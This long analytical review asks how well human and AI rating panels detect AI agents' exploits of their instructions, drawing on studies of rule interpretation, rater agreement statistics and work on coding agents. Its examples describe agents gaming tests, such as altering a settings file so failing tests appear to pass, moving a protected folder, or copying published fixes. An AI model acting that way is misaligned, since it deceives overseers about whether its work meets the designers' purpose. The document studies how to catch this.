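Empathy can have the opposite effect. Jennifer LaCosse and Victor Quintanilla (2021) asked American online workers about unclear everyday rules in places such as schools and workplaces. According to Palo Alto University's *Empathy for People who Transgress Everyday Institutional Rules may Promote Institutional Change*, people in the first two studies (725 and 1,159 participants) who empathised more with a rule-breaker were less likely to say the person had broken the rule. This held even after the researchers accounted for how harmful the act seemed.

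Those two studies were correlational, but in a third, with 1,073 participants, LaCosse and Quintanilla varied whether the person had acted selfishly or to help someone else. Participants were less likely to find a violation when the motive was altruistic. A fourth study, with 239 participants, also varied whether the rule didn't mention exceptions or explicitly allowed none. Participants were least likely to find a violation when the rule didn't mention exceptions and the motive was altruistic.

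A good motive doesn't necessarily make an act more compatible with a rule's purpose. A visitor who sneaks into a closed hospital ward to comfort a friend can spread as much infection as one who goes in to steal. So this work supports the view that people judge partly by their own morals, though an altruistic motive might also persuade them that the rule-maker would have allowed an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a 2025 paper by Almeida, Flanagan and Hannikainen titled *Trait Empathy Predicts Purposivist Rule Application*. The finding in the title fits LaCosse and Quintanilla's results in cases where the kind verdict also serves the rule's purpose, as when a restaurant admits a guide dog.

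Sympathy for the people an agent is trying to help could affect a panel in the same way. A panel might judge an agent more leniently for editing a forbidden file to get a charity's website ready before a fundraising appeal than for making the same edit for a bank, even if the designers' purpose in forbidding the edit was the same in both cases.

### Quick and slow judgements

A moral reaction can be immediate, but comparing an act with the words of a rule takes some care. In Study 4, some participants had to say within four seconds whether a person had violated a rule. Others had to wait at least fifteen seconds, during which they could reread the case and had to explain their answer in writing.

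The hurried participants said the rule was broken in 43% of cases that violated only its purpose, compared with 26% for those who had to wait. In cases that violated only its text, the hurried participants said it was broken 52% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had to wait. Time made little difference when text and purpose agreed. These results fit the earlier findings of Struchiner and colleagues on analytic thinking.

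Flanagan and colleagues take this as a sign that people start with moral intuitions and move back towards the text when they reflect. But every rule in Study 4 had a good purpose, so the hurried participants may have been following the rule-maker's purpose instead. The slower group also had to justify their answers in writing, which might account for some of the difference, because it's easier to defend a verdict by pointing to the text than by describing a feeling.

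If a panel of nine people voted independently at these rates, a majority would object to a purpose-only violation about 33% of the time when hurried and about 6% of the time when unhurried. This isn't a good reason to rush a panel that scores software, because participants in Study 4 judged things like dirty shoes on a carpet, which anyone can understand in four seconds. Someone who doesn't know what a settings file does needs time to find out before her reaction is useful.

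### Purposes that are hard to guess

Studies 5 and 6 tested purposes that were surprising but not evil. A host might ban shoes for an obvious reason, to keep the floor clean, or an obscure one, to reduce noise. A headmaster might ban phones so that pupils pay attention, or to stop them envying each other's accessories. In a pretest, 78 people rated the obvious purposes about 78% likely on average and the obscure ones about 34%. Study 5 also varied whether the person in the story knew the purpose. Participants always knew it, and rated each case from 1 (not a violation) to 4 (a violation).

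| What the act violates | Obvious purpose | Obscure purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Purpose only | 2.8 | 2.6 |

When the purpose was obscure, participants judged harmless breaches of a rule's wording more strictly. It made almost no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people judge others by what they ought to have known rather than what they actually knew. That is a moral standard too, since it seems unfair to expect someone to follow a purpose that nobody would guess.

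Study 6 repeated the comparison with and without time pressure. Participants were again stricter about text-only violations when the rule's purpose was obscure, but obscurity had no clear effect on how they judged purpose-only violations. In Study 5, participants had tended slightly to treat defeating an obvious purpose as worse than breaking the words. That tendency was less robust, since Study 6 participants who had to wait before answering rated text-only violations as the clearer breaches even when the purpose was obvious.

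An AI team could therefore tell both the agent and the panel about an unusual purpose and still get verdicts that follow the literal wording. The concern about fairness matters little for an AI system, but panel members may not set it aside, because they are used to judging people.

### Charity towards rule-makers

A defender of lay panels could reply that participants in Study 1 were being charitable. People normally assume that rule-makers have decent aims, and this assumption usually helps them work out what a rule-maker wants. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. Other research suggests that people intuitively find immoral events improbable, so readers may give less weight to an evil purpose because they doubt that anyone would pursue it.

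The reply also has a respectable legal version. *Purposes in law and in life* recounts that Henry Hart and Albert Sacks told interpreters to assume that a legislature consists of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". A judge who follows this advice and ignores an evil purpose isn't necessarily imposing her private morals, because she may think her role requires her to read every law this way.

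Surprise alone doesn't seem to explain Study 1 well. If charity means that readers discount any purpose they wouldn't have expected, evil and obscure purposes should have had similar effects. Instead, obscure purposes made people stricter about harmless breaches of the text but hardly changed their view of purpose-only violations. Evil purposes left the ratings for harmless breaches unchanged and made people much more lenient about purpose-only violations. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the studies used different rules and rating scales. Charity also doesn't easily explain the guide dog cases, since an owner's cruelty is very little evidence of why the city banned dogs.

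Alternatively, people may not accept an evil aim as the rule's real purpose, even when they read that it was the rule-maker's reason. The evidence is mixed. Participants in *Purposes in law and in life* identified a rule's purpose mostly by what people now use the rule for, and less by its moral value or the original intention. This suggests that people can recognise a bad purpose as a purpose and apply their morals later, when they decide whether someone has broken the rule.

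Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *From Artifacts to Human Lives*, found a larger role for morality. They asked 3,430 participants about the purposes of six kinds of things, including tools, social institutions and human lives. Moral considerations affected the answers for all six. They also found signs that people treat certain parties as authorities on what a particular item is for. If people see designers as the authority on their own instructions, a panel might accept the designers' stated purpose more readily than these other results suggest. However, the study didn't ask about AI instructions.

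Reading charitably makes a lay panel more reliable only if the designers' aims are decent and ordinary, as the panel assumes. Fuller contrasted law with a set of military orders, whose interpreter would have to work out what the high command wants. An AI objective is more like the orders, so a charitable reading can miss its purpose.

### A prediction for AI objectives

These experiments suggest that lay panels will match designers' considered verdicts best when the purpose of an AI objective is plainly good, and worst when it is morally neutral, commercial or disliked. This is a prediction, because the participants all judged people, not AI systems. It applies mainly to exploits, because text-only violations in Study 1 were rated the same whether the purpose was good or evil. Even when the purpose is good, the match may still be poor, since purpose-only violations of good rules averaged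 3.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

In the coding example, the designers tell the agent, "do not change any file in the tests folder". The table gives three invented reasons for that instruction, each with an exploit that defeats it. In the third case, the agent's repair accidentally makes it easier for customers to cancel a subscription.

| Designers' reason for the instruction | What the agent does | Designers' considered verdict | Predicted lay panel |
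|---|---|---|---|
| The software calculates drug doses, and the tests stop faulty versions from reaching patients | Alters a settings file so that failures appear as passes | Exploit | Most likely to object |
| Another team is working in the folder, and the designers want to avoid clashes | Moves the whole folder without changing any file in it | Exploit | Less likely to object |
| The tests check that customers must click through six screens to cancel a subscription | Alters a settings file so that a one-screen version passes | Exploit | Least likely to object |

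In the drug-dose case, panel members who care only about patients will reach the same verdict as those who care only about the designers' purpose. In the case of the other team, no patient is at risk, though some programmers will lose an afternoon because of the moved folder. A layperson may see nothing wrong with moving it, since the agent did as it was told. In the case of the cancellation screens, a member who has struggled to cancel a subscription may be pleased that the agent's version got through.

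A panel could still object in the third case because altering a test report looks dishonest. It would then agree with the designers without caring about their purpose. That agreement could fail in other cases, since an agent could defeat the same purpose without deception, for example by putting a one-screen cancellation link on a page that the tests don't check.

The prediction is least certain for neutral purposes, because Flanagan and colleagues tested only good and evil ones. People may give a purpose more weight the more they care about it, in which case neutral purposes should carry less weight than good ones and more than evil ones. Or they may follow any purpose they are told about unless they find it repugnant, in which case an ordinary commercial objective would carry about as much weight as a noble one.

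Some existing evidence suggests that laypeople consider a rule's purpose even when it has little moral importance. When they apply the no-shoes rule, they take into account the aim of keeping the floor clean. But mud on a friend's carpet harms someone they can easily picture, and they would be annoyed if it happened to them. A clash between two teams' edits is more remote. A lay panel therefore seems likely to give morally neutral purposes some weight, but less than the designers would.

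Researchers could test this by showing every participant the same instruction and the same altered settings file, then randomly assigning each person a good, neutral or disliked reason for the instruction. All three reasons should be equally easy to guess, so that surprise doesn't affect the answers. Real designers with each kind of purpose would also have to judge the file, to measure how far the panel departs from them. If participants given the neutral reason objected to the file about as often as those given the good one, designers of ordinary commercial software would have much less reason to distrust a lay panel.

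## Whether instructions, information or more raters can correct a panel

A company whose panel is too lenient about exploits could try to correct it by hiring more raters, telling them the purpose of the instruction, showing them cases that the designers have already decided, or asking a different question. Hiring more raters is the simplest option, and a short calculation can show when it would work.

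### What more raters can fix

Suppose raters score how well a solution complies with an AI objective, from 1 to 7, and the designers' considered verdict would be a 3. Each rater's score can miss this for two reasons. All the raters share a bias *b*, perhaps because they all lean towards the text. Each rater also makes an individual error, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of *s*. If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the mean score of *n* raters is:

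b² + s²/n

Adding raters shrinks the second term, because their independent errors partly cancel out, but leaves the first unchanged, because all raters share the same *b*. The table uses b = 0.8 and s = 1.5.

| Raters | From shared bias | From individual errors | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 2.89 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Going from one rater to nine removes more than two-thirds of the expected squared error. Going from nine to a hundred removes little more, and the error stays above 0.64 however large the panel is. If the company could halve the bias to 0.4, nine raters would have an error of 0.41, lower than that of a hundred raters with the original bias.

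A company that knew the bias could subtract it. Suppose the designers and the nine-person panel score the same 20 solutions, and the company corrects the panel's later scores by the average difference. If the bias is the same for every solution, this reduces the expected squared error from 0.89 to about 0.26.

However, a bias towards the text makes a panel too strict about harmless breaches of the wording and too lenient about exploits, so the average difference across both could be close to zero. The company would need a separate correction for each kind, and someone would then have to sort new solutions by kind, which requires knowing the purpose of the objective.

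### Why an agreement score can hide bias

The company might instead check how often the panel agrees with the designers. Suppose two panels each judge 100 solutions, and the designers consider 50 of them exploits.

| Result | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits flagged | 40 | 31 |
| Exploits missed | 10 | 19 |
| Acceptable solutions passed | 40 | 49 |
| Acceptable solutions wrongly flagged | 10 | 1 |
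| Agreement with the designers | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| McNemar's statistic | 0 | 16.2 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each flagged as many solutions as before but picked them at random. Because the designers flag half of the solutions, chance agreement is 50% for both panels. With observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for both.

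Kappa can't distinguish the panels because it treats a missed exploit and a false alarm as equally bad. *McNemar's test* uses only the disagreements and measures whether they go in one direction more often than chance would explain. Its statistic is the difference between the two error counts, squared and divided by their total. For Panel B that is (19 − 1)² / 20 = 16.2, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. If errors in each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would happen about once in 25,000 tries.

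Panel A's members could still share a bias. Suppose 25 of the acceptable solutions break the wording harmlessly, 25 break nothing, and all ten of Panel A's false alarms are among the harmless breaches. Panel A is then textualist, since it condemns harmless breaches and excuses exploits. McNemar's test doesn't detect it because the panel's false alarms and missed exploits balance. To detect the bias, the company would have to count errors separately for each kind of case.

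The test also depends on how common exploits are. Panel B misses 38% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable solutions. If it judged 1,000 solutions of which only 50 were exploits, it would miss 19 and wrongly flag 19. Kappa would still be 0.6, and McNemar's test would show no bias, even though the panel would still miss 38% of exploits. A company should therefore look at both error rates as well as any summary of them.

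### Instructing people to follow the text, the intention or the best policy

Changing a panel's instructions is an obvious way to try to correct its bias. Katz (2026), in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, tested whether instructions about how to read a law would make people less likely to favour a sympathetic person. The first study recruited 300 American laypeople, of whom 262 remained after attention checks. The second recruited 339 legal practitioners in Israel, most with experience of litigation, and 329 remained.

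Each participant judged four disputes over an ambiguous phrase. In one, passengers were entitled to $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late but took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In the sympathetic version, the crew's negligence caused the delay and the passenger rarely complained. In the unsympathetic version, bad weather caused it and the passenger complained habitually. The other three disputes were over whether leaving out drinking water for hikers or drug smugglers was littering, whether pasting a false visa into a real passport was forgery, and whether dictating a message while driving counted as texting.

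Katz randomly assigned participants an instruction to focus on the plain meaning of the text, on how the legislature would have intended the law to be interpreted, or on the best policy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often participants sided with the person in the sympathetic version than in the unsympathetic one.

| Instruction | Laypeople, all four disputes | Practitioners, flight and littering disputes |
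|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
| Legislature's intention | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Best policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

Sympathy influenced laypeople in all four disputes, but its effect on practitioners was statistically significant only in the flight and littering disputes. The practitioners' column covers only those two, so it overstates how much sympathy affected them in general. In Katz's preregistered regression on all four disputes, sympathy again had less effect under the plain-meaning instruction.

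Practitioners may have been less biased because of their training, but they also had to explain each answer in writing, and Katz gave them a less emotive version of the texting dispute. They seldom admitted to being influenced. Only 36 of their 1,316 explanations cited the facts that made the person more or less sympathetic.

Katz suggests that the plain-meaning instruction worked because focusing on the text makes it easier to ignore everything else. It didn't work by making the answers clearer, since people in a separate survey rated the text as no clearer than the legislature's intention or the best policy in any of the four disputes. In another of Katz's studies, people who already preferred textualism were no less biased, so recruiting self-described textualists might not have the same effect as instructing people to follow the text.

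For an AI objective, following the text is often the wrong way to remove the influence of sympathy. A panel that followed the plain meaning of the tests-folder instruction might treat a charity's agent and a bank's agent alike, but it would probably excuse both for altering the settings file. The sympathy gap measures only whether an irrelevant fact changes people's answers, so someone who classed the water as litter in every case would have a gap of zero even if the lawmakers had never meant the ban to cover it.

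### Telling people what the drafter intended

The intention instruction may have done badly because Katz didn't tell participants what the legislature had intended, so they had to guess. They could easily have guessed that lawmakers wanted to compensate a patient passenger whose crew had been negligent, but not a habitual complainer delayed by a storm, and so may have thought the sympathetic facts were relevant. Katz thinks the practitioners' explanations count against this possibility, since so few mentioned those facts.

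Suppose participants had also read that the legislature wanted to compensate people for all the time spent waiting before take-off. Both passengers would then deserve the $400, regardless of their characters. If the plain-meaning instruction worked by giving people one thing to focus on, a clear statement of intention might work just as well.

A statement of purpose would have to be specific, because saying that the legislature wanted to "treat passengers fairly" would leave as much room for sympathy as before. People can also know a purpose and give it little weight, as participants in Flanagan and colleagues' first study did when the purpose was evil.

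Researchers could test this by adding a fourth group to Katz's experiment and giving it both the intention instruction and a sentence from the drafter saying what was intended. That sentence would provide a right answer, so they could measure accuracy as well as sympathy. If the sympathy gap disappeared and most people gave the drafter's answer, the original problem was mainly a lack of information. If the gap remained, people were probably letting sympathy override an intention they knew.

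Designers of an AI objective are in a better position than Katz's participants were, because they can usually write that sentence themselves.

### Twelve ways to instruct an AI judge

He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI models as judges. They gave five models 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's answer complied with a principle adapted from Anthropic's published constitution. The models judged each answer without guidance and then under each of 12 interpretive strategies, most of them based on legal canons. Under the "Narrow" strategy, the models were to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and not guess at any broader intention. Under "Broad", they were to consider what "a reasonable human designer" of the principle would have wanted.

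He and colleagues measured disagreement with *entropy*, which is 0 if all five models give the same answer, 0.72 if one differs and 0.97 if they split three to two. The table shows the average entropy for the five principles that caused the most disagreement in a first test.

| The answer must ... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
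| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Most strategies made the models more consistent, but no strategy was best for every principle. Averaged over these five, Narrow and Broad did about equally well, at 0.58 and 0.59, compared with 0.67 for no strategy. So these results give little support to the idea that judges have to follow the text to be predictable.

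A strategy can also disrupt existing agreement. All 12 strategies lowered the average entropy for the principle about humanity's benefit. But in the 14% of cases where the models had all agreed without a strategy, the strategies introduced disagreement. Under all but one strategy, entropy rose more on average in those cases than it fell in the other 86%.

The models became more consistent, but they may not have moved closer to what the designers wanted. The same model sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same answer under Narrow and Broad, and at most one of those can match the designers' verdict. Under Broad, a model considers what a reasonable designer would have wanted, so if the actual designers had an unusual purpose, it has to guess, much like Katz's participants.

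Rewriting the principles to make judges more consistent has the same weakness. One method that He and colleagues tried turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every answer include a song or rhyme promoting safety and good behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but this requirement is no longer the original principle.

When they had no instructions, all five models tended to agree with Broad in cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts, whereas people in experiments usually favour the text when judging whether someone broke a rule. The difference may be because the principles were much vaguer than a ban on shoes. The models were also fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently. A company that replaces its lay panel with AI judges shouldn't assume that they will make the same mistakes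 as the panel.

### Stating the purpose and changing the question

Stating the purpose takes the designers less work than any other remedy that needs their help. It can correct mistakes that raters make because they don't know the purpose, such as approving the hour-old prices on the grain page.

Telling the panel a rule's purpose does less to correct its preference for the text, since most volunteers in the four-rule experiment knew each rule's purpose and still excused acts that violated only the purpose. The designers should therefore also tell the panel to judge by the purpose when it conflicts with the text. Nobody seems to have tested this information and instruction together by comparing a panel's verdicts with those of real designers.

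Stating a purpose that people dislike could even do harm. *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (2022) reports that good reasons for a rule made people more inclined to comply with it, but questionable reasons might make them less so. The research was about obeying rules, not judging whether others have obeyed them, but a panel that learns why the designers want customers to click through six screens to cancel a subscription may similarly become more lenient towards an agent that gets round the tests. The designers might be tempted to invent a nicer reason, but then they would get verdicts about a purpose they don't have.

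Another option is to ask the panel about facts instead of compliance. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of question using invented rules about office clothes, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Some online workers said only whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Others read a rule against those features and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and twenty people answered each kind of question about each item.

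People judging rule-breaking found fewer violations than people judging features. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Not knowing what the judgement was for doesn't fully explain the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group judging features the context, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", and this group's answers still differed from those of people judging rule-breaking.

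In the coding example, the designers could ask a software engineer, "After this change, will a failing test still show up as a failure?" If she answers no, she has identified the exploit, even if she would hesitate to say it violates the instruction. The designers can then judge for themselves whether the change defeats their purpose.

This remedy works only for exploits that the designers can anticipate well enough to ask about. It may also produce more false alarms. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's judgements of rule-breaking as the standard for an automated judge, so on their view the factual answers overstate violations. If the standard is instead the designers' considered verdict, either the factual question or the question about rule-breaking could be the better one to ask.

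### Rulings on sample cases

Designers can also show the panel how they judged earlier solutions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a version of this in which people or language models followed past decisions instead of written guidelines. They worked with three Reddit communities, which decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two demographic groups, which rated how toxic posts were.

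For each new case, software found past cases with similar wording. The person or model then marked which were similar enough to serve as precedents, and the decisions in those cases determined the new one. In four of the five groups, this method was more accurate than using guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models. Most changes to a panel's instructions seem likely to bring smaller gains.

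The gains were statistically significant only when the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own final decisions after they reviewed the past cases, and these weren't reliably better than decisions based on guidelines. So showing raters a few examples and then letting them vote as they like may not help much. The weak precedent in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* didn't detectably sway federal judges either.

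When precedents are binding, panel members decide which earlier solution a new one resembles rather than whether it complies, so their own views about text and purpose have less influence. They can still choose the wrong precedent. For example, a settings change that makes the tests run faster and one that hides failures might have nearly identical descriptions, but the designers would accept only the first. An exploit may also be so new that no earlier solution resembles it.

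The choice of sample cases also matters. If the designers supply 20 rulings on rewritten tests and honest repairs, a rater who follows the text and one who follows the purpose will both see their approach confirmed. Rulings on harmless breaches and exploits would be more useful, because the two approaches give different answers in those cases.

Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against the decisions of the community or group, which often depend on unwritten norms its members share. The designers of an AI objective may share fewer norms with their panel. If so, the panel would need examples more but might also find them harder to apply.

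### Deliberation and mixed panels

Raters can deliberate by thinking for longer or by discussing the case with each other. According to Katz, earlier studies found that a period of reflection, written reasons or a signed promise to be impartial can reduce bias. But reflection can also strengthen a preference for the text, as it did when Flanagan and colleagues made people wait and explain their answers. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes an expectation that writing reasons will make judges follow legal norms more strictly. Extra time is therefore more likely to correct sympathy or confusion than leniency towards exploits that comply with the text.

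Discussion is most useful when one member knows something that the others don't. An engineer who understands the settings file can explain it to eight people who would otherwise have approved it. If all nine already understand the file and believe that instructions should be read literally, they are more likely to reassure one another.

Discussion also makes the raters' errors less independent, because one persuasive member can mislead everyone. In the earlier example, nine independent raters had an expected squared error of 0.89. Suppose a discussion removed their shared bias but left their individual errors as large as before, and any two raters' errors now had a correlation of 0.5. The expected squared error would rise to 1.25. This is a pessimistic case, since a good discussion should make individual errors smaller too. A company can guard against this risk by recording each rater's verdict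 before the discussion as well as after.

A mixed panel can cancel its members' biases only if those biases go in opposite directions. Suppose laypeople score an exploit 0.8 points too leniently and lawyers score it 1.2 points too leniently. An equal mix would be 1.0 points too lenient, which is worse than laypeople alone. If engineers were 0.4 points too strict, an equal mix of laypeople and engineers would be only 0.2 points too lenient. But the company can't know each group's bias without comparing its scores with the designers', and then it could correct the scores directly or use the better group.

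Averaging also requires scores. If five laypeople and four engineers vote yes or no instead, the laypeople can decide every case on their own. It may be more useful to count the groups separately and send a solution to the designers whenever the two groups disagree. This might not create too much work, since majorities of lawyers and laypeople differed in only 34 of Martínez's 180 disputes. This approach would still miss any exploit that both groups excuse.

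### Predicting the designers' verdict

The last remedy is to ask raters what the designers would say instead of what they themselves think. A rater can answer that question without changing her morals or her theory of interpretation. She can hate the six cancellation screens, or think that an agent that got round the tests followed the instruction, and still predict that the designers would reject the agent's work.

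Asking a rater to predict the designers' verdict doesn't give her any new information, though. Katz's intention instruction was close to a request for a prediction, and sympathy still had a large effect on the answers. Even people with relevant expertise can predict others poorly, as lawyers did with laypeople's readings in Martínez's study. Raters making this prediction therefore need to know the purpose, and ideally some earlier rulings.

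Raters also need a reward for matching the designers rather than one another, because rewarding players for matching a partner pushed them towards the text in the coordination game. Telling raters afterwards which predictions were wrong, and why, could improve their later predictions.

For most AI objectives, the most promising combination is to tell the panel the purpose, show it the designers' rulings on difficult cases and ask it to predict how they would rule. The purpose covers solutions that don't resemble any earlier one, and the rulings show how the designers apply it when it conflicts with the text. No experiment has compared this combination with the alternatives, and it could fail if the designers' purpose is too vague to predict from.

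The company should test any improvement in the panel against designers' rulings that the panel hasn't seen, for the same reason researchers don't train a model on its test questions. It will need a fair number of them. If a panel catches all of ten hidden exploits, chosen at random from those it will face, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 30 exploits, the limit falls to about 10%. Thirty careful rulings are worth making if the agent will produce thousands of solutions, but if it will produce only forty, the designers might as well judge them all.

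## What comparisons of AI developers and raters show

To test panels directly, researchers would collect solutions that AI systems produced for real objectives, about 30 of each of the four kinds, and ask four groups to judge them. The designers of each objective would each record a considered verdict before hearing anyone else's. Lawyers, specialists and laypeople would then judge the same solutions from the same descriptions, and half of each group would also read the designers' purpose. The results would show how often each panel misses exploits, how often it condemns harmless breaches, and how often the designers disagree with one another.

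Nobody appears to have published this experiment, although one would be easy to miss in a literature spread across law, psychology and computer science. The closest studies each leave out at least two of the four groups, and some replace the designers with a language model or other researchers.

### Researchers and the raters they hire

AI companies train chatbots on the choices of hired raters, so they have compared those raters with their own researchers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, had raters at OpenAI choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, found that researchers at Anthropic agreed with online workers only about 63% of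 the time when choosing between chatbot replies.

Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is low. The tasks differed, but training may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI's researchers gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, while Anthropic's mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

All of these raters were stating preferences rather than judging compliance, and someone can prefer the clearer of two summaries even when both exceed a length limit. But the 73% figure shows why it is useful to measure how much designers disagree. Suppose that for every pair of summaries, 84% of researchers favour the same one. Two random researchers would then agree about 73% of the time. Even a panel that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random researcher only 84% of the time, so 77% is fairly good.

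### The public and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI later compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four possible replies to each.

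OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by how well they fitted the Spec, which the participants didn't read. On average, the participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

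The 80% figure measures how much people like the behaviour that the Spec calls for under a model's interpretation. It doesn't show whether they could tell if a reply complied with the Spec, or whether they would agree with its authors. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model's interpretation may therefore have been closer to public opinion than the authors' own, in which case 80% would overstate people's agreement with the authors.

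People who knew the intended interpretation took part in OpenAI's internal review, but OpenAI says they couldn't have provided the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the earlier stages needed. They could still have ranked a random sample of 200 replies, which would have shown how closely the model and the public each matched that interpretation.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It called a change a clarification if the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but the wording left it unclear, and a change of principle if the principles didn't support it. A clarification makes the text fit its existing purpose better rather than giving it a new one, as a change of principle does. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the Spec's writers were trying to achieve.

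LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual replies without necessarily considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. The public advised OpenAI in this process, but the company made the final decision.

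*CoVal*, a follow-up study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), tested whether written criteria could predict what people prefer. Participants in the original study had rated statements about what a good reply should do or avoid, and had added their own. The researchers used these ratings to score new replies and tested the scores on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. When two replies had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering for about 75% of pairs. A crowd's overall preference therefore seems easier to predict than one member's, but this doesn't make the crowd's preferences any closer to the designers'.

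Written criteria can at least show why a panel objects. In one case, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked a chatbot for a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants gave a negative rating to the criterion that the chatbot should help as long as its advice stayed within the law. They evidently didn't want it to help someone follow the words of a law while defeating its purpose. But they probably also found the manager's aim repugnant, so the rating doesn't show whether they cared about the lawmakers' purpose.

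### Researchers who decide what counts as an exploit

In studies of exploits, researchers often decide for themselves what counts as an exploit, without a panel of outsiders, and then use language models to find examples. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, gave coding agents bugs that the developers of open-source software had already fixed, so an agent with internet access could download the fix instead of working one out. The standard instructions neither allowed nor prohibited this. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks, the three models tested tried to find or recall an existing solution in 61% to 90% of runs.

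Downloading the fix is an exploit if the task is meant to measure how well an agent can repair software by itself. But if the designers only wanted working software, an agent that ignored a published fix would waste their money. Ludwig and colleagues didn't create these tasks, so they were acting as specialists rather than designers, although the tasks' creators would probably agree with them about downloads.

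Their treatment of memory is more debatable. Under their rules, an agent may think about code it remembers from training, but it is an exploit to write that code as the solution. A human engineer who remembers a colleague's fix for the same bug and reuses it is drawing on experience. But an agent that can solve only bugs it has already seen will disappoint anyone who relies on its score. Only the designers can say whether they meant the score to include this kind of memory.

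The researchers used the three language models they were testing as a panel to examine the record of each run. They told the panel that an agent had to write its own solution from scratch, so the panel didn't have to infer the purpose from instructions that left it unstated. It only had to decide whether the agent had looked for a solution elsewhere and whether that had helped.

To check the panel, two of the researchers labelled 400 runs by one of the models. In 87.8% of runs, they agreed with the panel about whether the agent had attempted an exploit, and in 82.3% they agreed about whether it had succeeded. Each researcher labelled different tasks, so nobody knows how often the two would have agreed. The table shows the results for attempts, with 100 runs in each row. The "originality rule" is an added instruction that forbids the agent from looking for or recalling existing solutions.

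| Instructions to the agent | Internet access | Attempts the researchers found | Of these, missed by the panel | Attempts only the panel found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 91 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Standard | No | 82 | 2 | 11 | 87% |
| With originality rule | Yes | 33 | 13 | 1 | 86% |
| With originality rule | No | 14 | 10 | 7 | 83% |

The panel's errors went in different directions under the two sets of instructions. Under the standard instructions, the panel was stricter than the researchers in 16 of 18 disagreements. With the originality rule, it was more lenient in 23 of 31, and it missed about half of the attempts the researchers had found. Its errors look balanced only when the two sets are combined, because it missed 25 attempts in total and reported 24 that the researchers didn't find.

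The panel's verdicts are the main evidence that the originality rule works. In the full experiment on these 300 tasks, the rule cut attempts to between 9% and 14% of runs. In the labelled runs with internet access, the panel's figures imply a fall from 96% to 21%, while the researchers' labels imply a fall from 91% to 33%. The rule clearly helped by either measure, but it looked more effective by the panel's. Ludwig and colleagues favoured tasks where results differed between conditions when choosing which to label, so the correction might not be the same for the whole set.

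The panel and the researchers agreed least about which attempts had succeeded when the agent had the standard instructions and no internet access. The researchers counted 24 of those 100 attempts as successes and the panel counted 30, but only 12 were on both lists. They agreed on 70% of the attempts, a kappa of only about 0.24. Without the internet, the only exploits that regularly succeeded relied on memory, and it is hard to tell whether an agent has remembered a fix or worked it out.

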